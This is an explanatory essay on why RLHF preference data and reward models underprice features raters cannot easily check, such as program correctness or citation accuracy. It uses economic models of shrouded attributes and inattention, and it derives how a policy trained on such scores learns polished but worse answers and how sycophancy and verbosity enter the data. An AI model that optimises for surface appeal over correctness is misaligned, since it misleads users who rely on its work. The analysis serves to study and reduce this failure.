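# How preference data and reward models underprice features that raters do not easily see

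## How preference labels become rewards, and what raters do not see

Developers train AI assistants in part on human judgements. Raters compare two or more outputs written for the same request and say which is better. A reward model, itself a language model, learns to predict those choices, and the assistant then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Raters work quickly, however, and some features that matter to users take longer to check than a rater spends on an answer. Raters can see length, layout and a confident tone in a normal reading, but they need more time to find out whether a program is correct, whether a source supports the claim that cites it, or what an offer will cost in the end. If raters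 give the features that are harder to check less weight than they would if they knew the facts, the labels undervalue those features, and the reward model can learn to do the same.

Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant for a short program to remove duplicates from her customer list, keeping only the most recent record for each email address. Answer A has headings, a comment on every step, a worked example and a closing note on how to adapt the code, and it is 300 words longer than answer B. But its program compares dates as text, character by character, so "9/30/2026" counts as later than "10/2/2026", and from October on it will discard newer records and keep older ones. The worked example uses two dates in early March, which the program happens to compare correctly. Answer B is a correct program of a dozen lines with one sentence of explanation. A rater with many comparisons to get through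 reads both answers and picks A.

### From a choice to a policy

The rater records the choice on a scale. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic that has no tie option. Training then commonly keeps only which answer won, so an entry in the preference data holds the request, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Some interfaces let the rater type notes, but the standard calculation uses neither the notes nor whether the rater ran the code. Lambert adds that the chosen answer is often incorrect. It was better than the alternative on the screen, but both may have been wrong.

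The Bradley-Terry model turns these records into scores. It gives every answer a score r and supposes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The log-odds of choosing A equal r_A − r_B. A gap of 1 means A has a 73% chance of being chosen. Conversely, if 73 of 100 raters pick the buggy answer, its score is one point higher than the correct answer's. Only the gaps matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well.

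Few answers collect a hundred votes, and the assistant will go on to write answers that nobody has rated, so the scores have to come from the text. Engineers usually take a language model that already follows instructions and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number. They then adjust the whole model to minimise the loss, −log P(chosen beats rejected), over the data. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score equally, 0.31 when the chosen answer is one point ahead, and 1.31 when it is one point behind, so training on each label pushes the chosen text's score up and the rejected text's score down. Such a reward model scores the shop owner's program without running it. Any pattern in the text that went with winning will raise the score. Correctness can be one of these patterns if correct programs won more often than their looks would explain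 and the model can recognise a correct program from its text.

The last step trains the policy, the system that writes the answers. It samples an answer to a request, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this would drag the policy a long way from the competent model it started as, so the objective subtracts a penalty:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

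KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which limits how much it can change to increase the reward. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established the classic training method, used about 33,000 requests for the reward model and 31,000 for this last step.

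Developers have since adopted more training methods. One popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so whatever weights the labels contain pass straight to the policy. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert and his colleagues named in late 2024, was a larger change. It bases the reward on a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. A test that ran the shop owner's program on October dates would catch the bug whatever the raters thought of the layout. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model mostly this way and used preference reward models only in a final mixed stage. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Developers still use preference labels for what these checks don't cover, and Lambert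 thinks the labels mainly affect style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

### Weights, prices and the shrouded feature

The simplest way to break down a score is to assume that it is the sum of contributions from each feature. A feature's weight is how much one more unit of it raises the log-odds of being chosen, or the reward, with other features held fixed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every extra hundred words adds 0.4 and a correct program adds 0.2 over a buggy one, with length also standing in for tidiness. Answer A then gains 1.2 from its 300 extra words, and B gains 0.2 from being correct. The difference is 1, the gap that corresponds to A's 73% of the votes.

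Weights from different sources are hard to compare because they can be on different scales. A careful group of raters and a careless one can differ in this way, and so can a set of labels and a reward model. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of a stated visible feature removes the scale, and the result is the feature's price. In the example, correctness has a weight of 0.2 and a hundred words of extra text have a weight of 0.4, so the price of correctness is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, which means the raters treat a working program as worth fifty words of extra text.

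Now let someone tell the same raters, before they choose, that A's program discards newer records from October on. Say that correctness then gets a weight of 2.0. This is its informed weight, the weight the same raters give the feature when they plainly know its value. The gap becomes 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8, A's share of the votes drops to 31%, and the price of correctness rises to 500 words. Underpricing means that the price in the labels or the reward model lies below the price that informed weights imply, as fifty words lies below 500. (The actual weight divided by the informed one, a tenth in this case, is the raters' attention share.)

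Correctness in this example is a shrouded feature, one that matters to the user but a rater does not notice without extra effort, skill or time. The word "shrouded" comes from the economics of add-on prices.

### Shrouded attributes in markets

Printer makers advertise cheap printers and say little about ink, although the cartridges cost ten times as much as the printer over its life. In a survey cited by Gabaix and Laibson (2006) in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, only 3% of printer owners claimed to have known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Banks treat account fees in much the same way. Economists have to explain why competition does not end this practice. If every buyer assumed that an unadvertised price was probably high, firms with low add-on prices would gain by publishing them, and buyers would soon infer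 that the firms that stayed silent had the worst offers. Gabaix and Laibson therefore assume two kinds of buyer. Sophisticated buyers take the add-on into account even when they cannot see its price, while myopic, or naive, buyers ignore it when choosing.

In Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, a room costs the hotel $100 to supply. A myopic guest also spends $20 on parking, telephone calls and room service, which cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80. An honest rival could offer a $100 room with free extras and warn the public about other hotels' charges. But a guest who hears the warning can still book the $80 room and avoid the extras, an inconvenience equivalent to $10 for her. That total of $90 is still less than the rival's $100, so she doesn't switch. The rival gains no customers, even if advertising is free. Gabaix and Laibson call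 this the curse of debiasing.

This does not hold in every market. Under their first proposition, firms can go on shrouding if the share of myopic buyers exceeds the cost of avoiding the add-on divided by the highest price firms can charge for it. For the hotel, that threshold is 10/20, or one half. If 60% of guests are myopic, the extras bring in an average of $12 a guest and the room sells for $88. A sophisticated guest then pays $98 in total, including $10 to avoid the extras, which is still less than the honest rival's $100. If only 40% are myopic, the room sells for $92 and her total rises to $102, so she chooses the rival.

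The buyer in this model corresponds fairly well to a rater. In an appendix, Gabaix and Laibson derive demand from the perceived value of each offer plus a random disturbance. With two sellers and a common kind of disturbance (the Gumbel distribution), their demand curve is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula, with perceived value in place of the score. The myopic buyer's perceived value leaves out the ink, much as the hurried rater's score leaves out the date comparison. They also sketch a variant in which buyers can freely see all prices, but myopic buyers do not think of the add-on. This is even closer to the rater's position, since the faulty line of code is visible on the screen.

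The comparison with a seller who hides information fits preference labeling poorly. Gabaix and Laibson define a shrouded attribute as one that a firm hides even though it could reveal it at almost no cost. They report that on Hewlett-Packard's website, the cost of printing was more clicks away from a printer's home page than any other information about the printer. They distinguish shrouding from ordinary search costs and warn that a survey showing uninformed buyers could reflect either. Nobody hid the bug in answer A, which is hard to find because checking code is hard. A printer maker could disclose printing costs for almost nothing, but disclosing the bug requires someone to find it first by running the program on the right dates.

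Two further differences limit the analogy. In the hotel example, the curse of debiasing depends on myopic buyers subsidizing sophisticated ones. Attentive raters get no such benefit from other raters' inattention, so the example is not evidence that labels must stay skewed. Buyers also pay for what they overlook and learn from it. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers incur fewer add-on fees the longer they hold an account. A hired rater moves on to the next pair and does not experience the later consequences of missing something.

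### When a feature can be known

Economists have long classified qualities by when a buyer can judge them. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, restates his 1970 distinction between search qualities, such as the style of a dress, which a buyer can determine by inspection before purchase, and experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, which he cannot. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after purchase. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, observe that a repair shop's customer still worries, after the repair and the bill, that he paid for work nobody did. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, list the provision of software among the prime examples, along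 with repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city.

Nelson's terms apply to qualities rather than whole goods, so they suit an assistant's answers, since a single answer usually has qualities of all three sorts.

| | On reading (search) | After use or a check (experience) | Perhaps never (credence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | Length, comments, neat layout | Whether the program gives right results on real data | A security hole that nobody has exploited yet |
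| Citation accuracy | That the claim carries a reference | Whether the source, once opened, supports the claim | Whether the answer left out better sources that disagree |
| Fine-print costs | The headline price | The fees on the bill | Whether another offer would have served as well for less |

Citation accuracy fits the middle column only loosely. It is a search quality for a reader who spends a few minutes checking that the source supports the claim before relying on it. For a reader who does not check, it is closer to a credence quality, because ordinary use may never expose a false citation the way a crash exposes a bug. The bug in answer A is also hard to place in one column. An experienced programmer may notice the text comparison at a glance, whereas the shop owner will not find out until October, if at all. Whether a feature is shrouded therefore depends on who the raters are and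 how long they have.

Most labels record what a rater thought after reading a response, so they reflect the features in the middle and right-hand columns only to the extent that raters do extra work. In Nelson's account, buyers influence experience qualities mainly by deciding whether to buy again. A rater who chooses before anyone has used the answer has no such influence. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a deployed assistant are somewhat closer to Nelson's repeat purchase, since a user can press one after the code has failed, though she has to come back to do it.

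### What underpricing is not

A low weight on correctness can have other causes, and some of them call for different remedies or for none.

The most familiar errors are random. Raters slip, tire, or face two answers so alike that the choice is close to a coin toss; Lambert reproduces such a pair that ChatGPT showed him. These errors shrink all the weights by the same proportion. If they halve the weight of a hundred words to 0.2 and that of correctness to 0.1, the vote moves closer to fifty-fifty, but correctness is still worth fifty words. Errors confined to the hidden feature change that ratio. When a rater tries to trace the code and gets it wrong, only the weight of correctness falls. This counts as underpricing by the definition above, because the informed weight assumes that she knows the feature's true value.

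Raters may also know about the bug and not mind. A student who wants to see how such a program is laid out could reasonably prefer A even after someone points out the bug. The weight she gives correctness when informed is also low, so there is no shortfall to fix, and raising the reward for correctness would override her actual preference.

Some features of an answer are unknowable to any rater at the time of the choice, such as whether a software library the answer relies on will still have a maintainer in two years. They differ from shrouded features, which a rater could discover with more time or skill. A low weight on an unknowable feature is not evidence that raters were inattentive, and their votes provide no benchmark for that weight.

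Of these, a liking for a visible feature is the hardest to distinguish from underpricing. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth) among the known biases of preference data. If raters strongly like long answers, the price of correctness in words will be low, because it is the weight on correctness divided by the weight on length. Suppose that price is fifty words. If raters would still trade a bug they knew about for fifty more words, the informed price is also fifty words, and correctness is not underpriced, however odd their taste. But raters may value length for what it suggests about things they cannot check. Nelson argued that buyers who learn little directly about experience qualities take heavy advertising as a sign of a better buy, and a rater may similarly take 300 careful-looking words as a sign of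 careful code. Telling the rater about the bug would then lower the weight on length as well as raise the weight on correctness, and both changes would raise the price in words.

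## A model of the inattentive rater

A rater who takes 300 careful-looking words as a sign of careful code is guessing about code she has not checked. Economists have a simple formula for such guesses, and with one addition it gives the weights that features receive in the labels.

### What the rater perceives

Let v be the amount of a visible feature in an answer and h the amount of a hidden one, both measured from their averages. To a rater who knew both, the answer would be worth

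a·v + b·h

so a and b are the informed weights. The actual rater sees v and has at best an impression of h. Gabaix (2019), in *Behavioral inattention*, a survey of the economics of the subject, writes the perceived amount of such a feature as m times the true amount plus (1 − m) times a default, the amount that comes to mind without thinking. At m = 1 a person perceives the truth, and at m = 0 she relies on the default alone.

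A rater can have a low m without being lazy. Suppose she skims the code and forms an impression equal to the true h plus a random error. If h and the error are both normally distributed, her best estimate moves from the default towards the impression by a fraction equal to the variance of h divided by the sum of the variances of h and the error. When the error has three times the variance of h, that fraction is a quarter, and a sensible rater with such a noisy impression should adjust no further. The error also adds some randomness to her choices, which Gabaix's simpler models and the arithmetic below leave out.

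For a shopper, the default is typically the average. A rater has v in front of her, so a better default is the average h among answers with that much v, written E[h given v]. This is the addition. She then perceives the answer's value as

a·v + m·b·h + (1 − m)·b·E[h given v]

If the expected h rises in a straight line with v, so that E[h given v] = g·v, collecting the terms gives

[a + (1 − m)·b·g]·v + m·b·h

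The weight on the hidden feature h has fallen from b to m·b, and the weight on the visible feature v has risen from a to a + (1 − m)·b·g, because v also stands in for the part of h that the rater missed.

With the invented values a = 1, b = 2, m = 0.25 and g = 0.3, the weight on v becomes 1 + 0.75 × 2 × 0.3 = 1.45, and the weight on h becomes 0.5. The weight on h relative to the weight on v therefore falls from 2 to about 0.34. If raters could infer nothing about h from v, this ratio would fall only to 0.5. The rest of the drop comes from the inflated weight on v. An attention share of a quarter thus reduces the ratio to about a sixth of its informed level.

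If answer A is one unit better than answer B on v and one unit worse on h, raters with full attention see a gap of 1 − 2 = −1 and choose A 27% of the time. Inattentive raters see a gap of 1.45 − 0.5 = 0.95 and choose A 72% of the time. They usually choose the worse answer, even though they have the same tastes as the attentive raters.

If g is accurate, these raters are right to rely on v, since someone who cannot check h judges better by using v than by ignoring it. The error arises when a reward model treats 1.45 as the value of v itself. Raters may also have the wrong g. Someone who learned from human writers that a long, tidy answer took effort may apply that belief to a system that produces length and tidiness with almost no effort. She gives v the same weight of 1.45, but now her own inference from v to h is also unreliable.

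The belief g can also be negative. Raters who suspect padding might have g = −0.3, which lowers the weight on v to 0.55 and makes the price of h 0.91, still less than half the informed price. In general, the price is below the informed one as long as a + b·g is positive, which means that a rater whose only information about h is v would still prefer more v.

### One average, different raters

The same m can describe quite different groups of raters. Take two answers with equal v that are one unit apart on h. If every rater has m = 0.25, the better answer's lead is 0.5 and it gets 62% of the votes. If instead a quarter of the raters check everything and the rest check nothing, the first group chooses the better answer 88% of the time and the second chooses at random, so the better answer gets about 60% of the votes. The average attention share is a quarter in both cases, and an engineer would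 need thousands of pooled votes on such pairs to notice a difference.

The two groups differ more when the defects are larger. When the answers are three units apart on h, the uniformly inattentive raters choose the better one 82% of the time, but the mixed group still does so only 62% of the time. Three quarters of its members would choose at random however bad the bug was, so the better answer can never get more than 62.5% of the group's votes.

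Pooling votes also leads the model to underestimate the raters' average attention. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the mixed group's votes on the one-unit pairs would give h a weight of 0.39, as if everyone had an attention share of 0.19. Fitted to the three-unit pairs, it would give h a weight of 0.17 per unit, which implies a share of about 0.08. Both shares are below the true average of 0.25, and they differ only because the pairs differ.

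Records that identify the rater can help, because in the mixed group some people pick the answer that is one unit better 88% of the time and others 50%, while in the uniform group everybody picks it 62% of the time. They do not help if each person's attention is all or nothing, so that she checks one answer in four and skims the others, because every rater would then score about 60%. Only a record of what she did on each pair, such as whether she ran the code, would show which votes to trust. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) similarly models attention to an attribute as a probability.

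### How much shoppers overlook

Economists estimate m by comparing how people respond to a cost they can overlook with how they respond to the same cost when it is clearly displayed. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, did this in a Northern California supermarket where shelf prices excluded the 7.375% sales tax added at the register. For three weeks in early 2006, they put a second tag showing the price with tax below the original price tags of about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants. A shopper who already allowed for the tax would learn nothing from the new tag.

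Sales of the tagged goods fell by 2.2 units a week per product category, relative to untagged toiletries and to the same goods in two other stores. That was 7.6% of the usual 29 units. Based on the store's records, a 1% price rise was estimated to cut sales by 1.59%. If every shopper had been ignoring the tax, revealing it should have cut sales by 1.59 × 7.375, or 11.7%. The actual fall was 65% of that, which means shoppers had been overlooking 65% of the tax, so m was 0.35.

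The estimate comes from one store, and Chetty and his colleagues concede that 750 new tags may have deterred some customers for other reasons. When they repeated the analysis on thousands of made-up interventions in other weeks, stores and products, about 7% produced a fall in quantity as large as the real one. They therefore ran a second test on American beer consumption from 1970 to 2003. States levy an excise tax on beer, which is included in the posted price, and most also levy a sales tax at the register. A 1% rise in price through the excise tax cut consumption by 0.87%, against 0.20% for the sales tax, a ratio of 0.23. Part of the gap arises because the sales tax also raises the price of other goods. Correcting for this raises the sales-tax response to 0.33% and the ratio to 0.38. Controlling for the business cycle lowers the sales-tax response again, and Gabaix's survey lists an m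 of only 0.06 for beer. All these estimates are well below 1, but the beer data do not determine m precisely.

People knew about the tax but left it out when estimating their bill, so ignorance does not explain the results. In a survey of grocery shoppers, the median respondent knew whether seven of eight products were taxed. Chetty and his colleagues also showed students photographs of the shelves and asked for the total bill for two items. With the ordinary tags, 18% came within 25 cents of the correct total, compared with 75% with the new tags. Similarly, a programmer who knows that dates stored as text sort badly can still overlook the line that sorts them.

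Hossain and Morgan made a similar comparison using shipping charges on eBay. In *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, they auctioned 40 music CDs and 40 Xbox games, varying the split between opening bid and shipping while holding the minimum total price fixed. Bidders who counted shipping in full would have lowered their bids by the amount of the charge. The 2006 version, *plus shipping and handling*, reports more bidders and higher revenue with a low opening price and a high shipping charge, provided the charge was not excessive. The exception was CDs with a minimum total of $8, more than half their retail price, for which the 2005 version reports no systematic difference.

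StubHub, a ticket resale website, ran a much larger experiment for twelve days in August 2015. It showed half its American users the full price from the start and the other half a price that left out the fee of about 15% until checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) reports that the second group was 14% more likely to buy and spent about 21% more. Its buyers also chose tickets that cost about 5% more, often nearer the stage. Hiding a percentage fee makes the price difference between a better seat and a worse one look smaller, so it affects which product people choose as well as whether they buy. Blake and colleagues do not estimate m because they could not tell how much more visible the upfront display made the fee.

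Experience only slightly weakened the effect of hidden fees on StubHub. Revealing fees late in the purchase still raised spending by 15% among users with ten or more recorded visits. These users were not a random sample, so the comparison is only suggestive, but beer drinkers also showed no sign of learning to account for sales tax over three years.

Gabaix gathers eleven estimates of m. The table gives nine of them and leaves out two on how stock prices respond to company earnings. The third column gives the size of the overlooked part relative to the rest of the price or quantity.

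| What people bought or judged | What they could overlook | Relative size | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Future petrol costs | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| CDs on eBay, larger shipping share | Shipping | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| CDs on eBay, smaller shipping share | Shipping | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Goods in an online experiment | Sales tax at three times the normal rate | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Mileage of used cars | Digits after the first | 0.10 | 0.69 |
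| Supermarket toiletries | Sales tax | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Goods in an online experiment | Sales tax at the normal rate | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Beer | Sales tax | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| iPods on eBay | Shipping | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The eleven estimates average 0.44, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Attention clearly rises with the stakes, and the curve Gabaix fits to the estimates has m at exactly zero for anything below 3% of the base price. He warns that the pattern looks tidy partly because the tasks were about equally hard. The used-car estimate is well above the pattern, probably because a tenth of a car's mileage is worth a lot of money.

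The online experiment in the table, by Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, also shows how attention varies between people. At normal tax rates, the mean of m was 0.25 and its variance was at least 0.13. If everyone's m lies between 0 and 1, a group with that mean can have a variance of at most 0.19, which occurs when a quarter of its members attend fully and the rest not at all. The shoppers' variance was at least about 70% of that maximum, which puts them closer to the mixed group of raters than to the uniform one.

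### Does the weight depend on the pair?

So far m has been a fixed number for each rater. This means that h has weight m·b in every comparison, doubling the size of a defect doubles its effect on the log-odds, and adding the same 500 words to both answers changes nothing. The shopping estimates are evidence against a fixed m, since m was higher for larger charges. A rater probably has a much higher m for a program that fails to run than for one that goes wrong months later.

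In Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer's economic model, as Gabaix presents it, buyers give extra weight to the feature that stands out most from the average of the options on offer, and a given difference stands out less when the amounts are large. The usual example is a choice between two wines, with qualities of 30 and 20. They cost $20 and $10 in a shop, and $60 and $50 in a restaurant. Without the extra weight, a buyer who values each wine at its quality minus its price would be indifferent in both places. How much an attribute stands out is measured as its distance from the average, divided by the sum of the attribute and the average. For the more expensive wine in the shop, this is 5/35, or 0.14, for price and 5/55, or 0.09, for quality, so the buyer gives price more weight and takes the cheaper bottle. In the restaurant, the figure for price falls to 5/115, or 0.04, so she gives quality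 more weight and takes the better bottle.

The same calculation works for answers. Suppose one answer has 600 words and six sound citations out of ten, and the other has 300 words and eight sound citations. Length has a salience of 0.14 for the longer answer and 0.20 for the shorter, while citations have 0.08 and 0.07, so length is more salient in both. If both answers were 1,500 words longer, the salience of length would fall to about 0.04 and citations would be more salient. Salience theory therefore predicts that the weight raters give to sound citations varies from pair to pair, so the average weight in a set of labels depends partly on which answers the developer paired.

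The calculation assumes that the rater already knows how many citations hold up, but she cannot notice a contrast in something she has not perceived. Salience therefore better explains why a rater neglects a fee printed in small type, or test results shown beside the code, than why she misses a bug that takes ten minutes to find. Theories of contrast also conflict. In Kőszegi and Szeidl's model of focusing, people give more weight to the dimensions on which the options differ most, so one striking difference in layout could outweigh a dozen small factual slips that together matter more. Bushong and colleagues assume that a wider range on a dimension makes each unit of it count for less. Gabaix describes both models, which imply opposite effects on the weight given to length when a very long answer is put beside a very short one.

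The nearest evidence to preference labeling comes from survey experiments in which people choose between two profiles with randomly assigned attributes, such as profiles of political candidates. In *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, Fu and Li (2025) argue that a short list of attributes draws people's attention to the attributes on it. They predict that an attribute's measured effect will shrink, or even change sign, as the list grows, and report that existing studies and their own preregistered experiments support this. If raters behave similarly, a form that asks about correctness, tone and length will produce different weights from one that asks only which answer is better, even with the same people and the same answers.

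A third explanation doesn't require raters to neglect any feature. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) assume that weighing one advantage against another is hard. A phone plan at $11 a month and $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one at $10.95 and $4.45, because the monthly fees almost match. Comparing the second plan with one at $32 a month and $1.60 per gigabyte is harder. In their model, a comparison is easier when the difference in value is larger relative to a measure of how dissimilar the options are, and easiest when one option is at least as good on every feature. Their experiments covered multi-feature goods, lotteries and delayed payments. When people faced the same problem again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently on the problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest.

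When people choose between two options, this difficulty makes them less consistent but doesn't tilt them towards either one. The answer that is a unit better on v and a unit worse on h got 27% of the votes when raters paid full attention. Complexity could raise that to 40% or 45%, but not to the 72% that inattentive raters gave it. A clear majority for the answer that informed raters reject is therefore evidence of something besides complexity.

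Even when every rater attends fully, complexity can make the weight of h relative to v look too low if someone fits one set of weights to all the pairs. Suppose again that a = 1 and b = 2, and that difficulty halves the log-odds whenever the two features conflict. When one answer is a unit better on both features, the log-odds in its favour are 3. When one answer is a unit better on v and the other is a unit better on h, the log-odds are 0.5 in favour of the answer better on h. The additive weights that reproduce both values are 1.25 for v and 1.75 for h, a ratio of 1.4 instead of the correct 2. An analyst can guard against this by looking at the conflicting pairs separately.

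Complexity does bias the result when there are more than two options. Shubatt and Yang's model reproduces the decoy effect, in which people choose A more often after the addition of an option that is clearly worse than A but hard to compare with B. A developer who asks raters to rank several answers at once could cause this effect by accident if two of the answers are nearly identical.

### From shoppers to raters

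None of the people in these field studies were paid to judge, so the studies' values of m should not be applied to raters. Unlike a shopper, a rater is not harmed by what she overlooks, so her m would be near zero if attention depended only on private stakes. But she is instructed to look for quality and her employer may review her work, whereas a shopper has no such instructions or review. The first difference would make a rater's m lower than a shopper's and the second would make it higher, and the shopping data don't show which effect is stronger.

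Shoppers can also reconsider when a hidden fee appears at checkout. On StubHub, 28% of users who had not yet seen the fee went on from the event page to a particular ticket, compared with 24% of those who had. At checkout, when the first group saw the fee, only 19% of them completed the purchase, compared with 33% of the second group. Blake and colleagues also describe a study of a German cinema chain that showed its surcharge for 3D films only at checkout. More customers began a purchase and more abandoned it, and the two effects cancelled out. A rater has no later stage at which to reconsider, so her vote is closer to a shopper's first click on a ticket, and the effect on final sales may understate how much a hidden feature distorts labels.

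Reminders that work in a supermarket may also do little for a rater, because she would still have to find the bug.

The most serious difference is that preference data has no benchmark for separating m from b. Chetty and his colleagues could calculate m because a dollar of tax costs a shopper exactly as much as a dollar on the price tag, so her response to posted prices shows how she would respond to the tax if she took it fully into account. For a program's correctness, the votes show only the product m·b, and nothing else on the rater's screen has a weight known to equal b.

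## Why votes alone cannot separate inattention from indifference

If the votes show only the product m·b, a developer who finds a low weight on correctness cannot tell whether raters missed the bugs or saw them and did not mind. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) extends the problem to raters whose attention changes from one comparison to the next, and asks what a developer could recover even with unlimited votes. Xing starts from rational inattention, an economic theory of why people overlook things.

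### When checking has a cost

In this theory, a person decides how much to find out before she chooses. Information improves her choice but costs effort, so she stops when further checking is no longer worth it. The theory measures information by how closely her choice follows the facts (technically, the mutual information between the two) and charges her an amount κ for each unit. Her best strategy then has a simple form. Given the facts about answers A and B,

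log-odds of choosing A = default + β × true difference

The true difference is how much better A is than B when both are fully considered. β equals 1/κ, so it falls as checking takes more effort. This β is unrelated to the β on the KL penalty in training. The default reflects how often she would choose A on average, across all the facts she considers possible.

Suppose A looks 0.2 better to a rater at a glance, while features she cannot see at a glance are equally likely to make it 2 better or 2 worse. If β is 0.25, her best strategy is to choose A 80% of the time when the hidden features favour it and 60% of the time when they count against it, even though A is then worse by 1.8 overall.

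A slightly larger visible lead would stop her checking altogether. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, give a formula for the lead at which this happens. For this rater it is 0.48, less than a quarter of what the hidden features might be worth, and beyond it she always picks A. If checking took her a quarter of the effort, she would still do some checking until A's visible lead reached about 1.3.

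These figures assume that the rater knows the odds of a hidden defect and wants to choose the better answer. A developer can't take either for granted. Xing therefore treats the formula as an assumption about votes, motivated by rational inattention but not fully derived from it, and lets the default include any effect of layout or answer order.

The earlier rater with an attention share of 0.25 fits the same formula, with a β of 0.25 and a default of 1.2 for each unit by which A leads on the visible feature. Xing adds that β can differ between comparisons, since some faults are much easier to find than others.

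### Close pairs and hidden differences

A near-even vote can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way few raters noticed. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". Under the formula, a 60% vote for A (log-odds of 0.4) has at least three explanations. The values in the table are invented.

| What happened | Default | β | True difference | Log-odds |
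|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better and raters noticed | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A is much better but few raters noticed | 0 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| A is worse but looks better | 0.9 | 0.25 | −2 | 0.4 |

A Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of 0.4 in every case. Xing advises developers to be especially suspicious of near-even splits on safety-relevant pairs, where a large hidden difference is most plausible. But raters can agree clearly on the worse answer when the default is strong, so developers who followed this advice would miss the shop owner's buggy program, which won 73% of the votes.

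### Right majorities, wrong ranking

Varying attention can mislead a reward model even when there are no defaults and most raters choose correctly on every pair. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. For some small number ε, the log-odds are

- ε for A over B,
- ε for A over C,
- 5ε for B over C.

One can imagine three programs, A, B and C. B and C are nearly identical, except that C has an obvious mistake in a line that B gets right, so raters easily see that B is better. A is the best of the three, but its author used an unfamiliar style, so raters struggle to compare it with B or C. In the formula, β is ε for A against B, ε/2 for A against C and 5ε for B against C.

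No set of scores can reproduce these votes. If A leads B by ε and B leads C by 5ε, A should lead C by 6ε, but its lead in the votes is only ε. A Bradley-Terry fit has to spread the discrepancy of 5ε over the three pairs. When ε is small and the pairs are equally common, each pair takes a third of it. A's lead over C rises from ε to 8ε/3, B's lead over C falls from 5ε to 10ε/3, and A's lead over B falls from ε to −2ε/3, so the fitted model ranks B first.

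The reversal does not depend on ε being tiny. At ε = 0.4, raters choose A over B 60% of the time, but the fitted model predicts they will choose B 53% of the time. A policy trained on these scores would learn to write answers like B.

The fitted ranking also depends on which pairs the developer shows to raters. For small ε, if raters compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other two pairs, the fit would rank A first, even with the same answers and the same raters.

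Xing proves that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a set of votes exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A. In the example they add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. A non-zero sum does not mean that the majority preferences form a cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, note that a cycle occurs only when the part of the votes that scores cannot reproduce outweighs the part that they can.

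The loop condition cannot detect underweighted features. If every rater overlooks the hidden feature to the same extent on every pair, the log-odds still add up, and the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes with too low a weight on that feature. A consistent liking for a familiar format also satisfies the condition, because it becomes part of the score. A developer who finds no loops in the votes therefore cannot infer whether raters noticed the bugs.

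### Why more votes or a larger model do not help

A developer could avoid the reversal in the three-answer example by counting majorities, since A wins both of its comparisons. More generally, if defaults are zero and every β is positive, the majority on each pair shows which answer is better, but not by how much. With different values of β, the same votes would fit true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 or of 100, 1 and 0.

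If the defaults are unknown, we cannot even recover the order of the answers' rewards from the votes. Xing shows that for any rewards and any values of β, some set of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. Someone could therefore claim that C is the best of the three answers and attribute all its losses to its appearance, and no number of further votes of the same kind could refute this.

More votes give a better estimate of the log-odds on each pair. But the log-odds equal the default plus β times the true difference, and many combinations of these three values give the same total. Even if the developer knows the default, doubling the true difference and halving β leaves every vote probability unchanged. A larger reward model has the same problem, because at best it predicts the votes perfectly. The developer can narrow the possibilities by assuming, for instance, that the default depends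 only on length or that β is the same for all coding questions, but the result then depends on assumptions that the votes cannot confirm.

Inattention is expensive even in the favourable case where the developer knows β and there is no default. Suppose the developer only wants to know which of two answers is better, knows that they differ by δ, and accepts a probability α of being wrong. Xing proves that the number of labels n must satisfy

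n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

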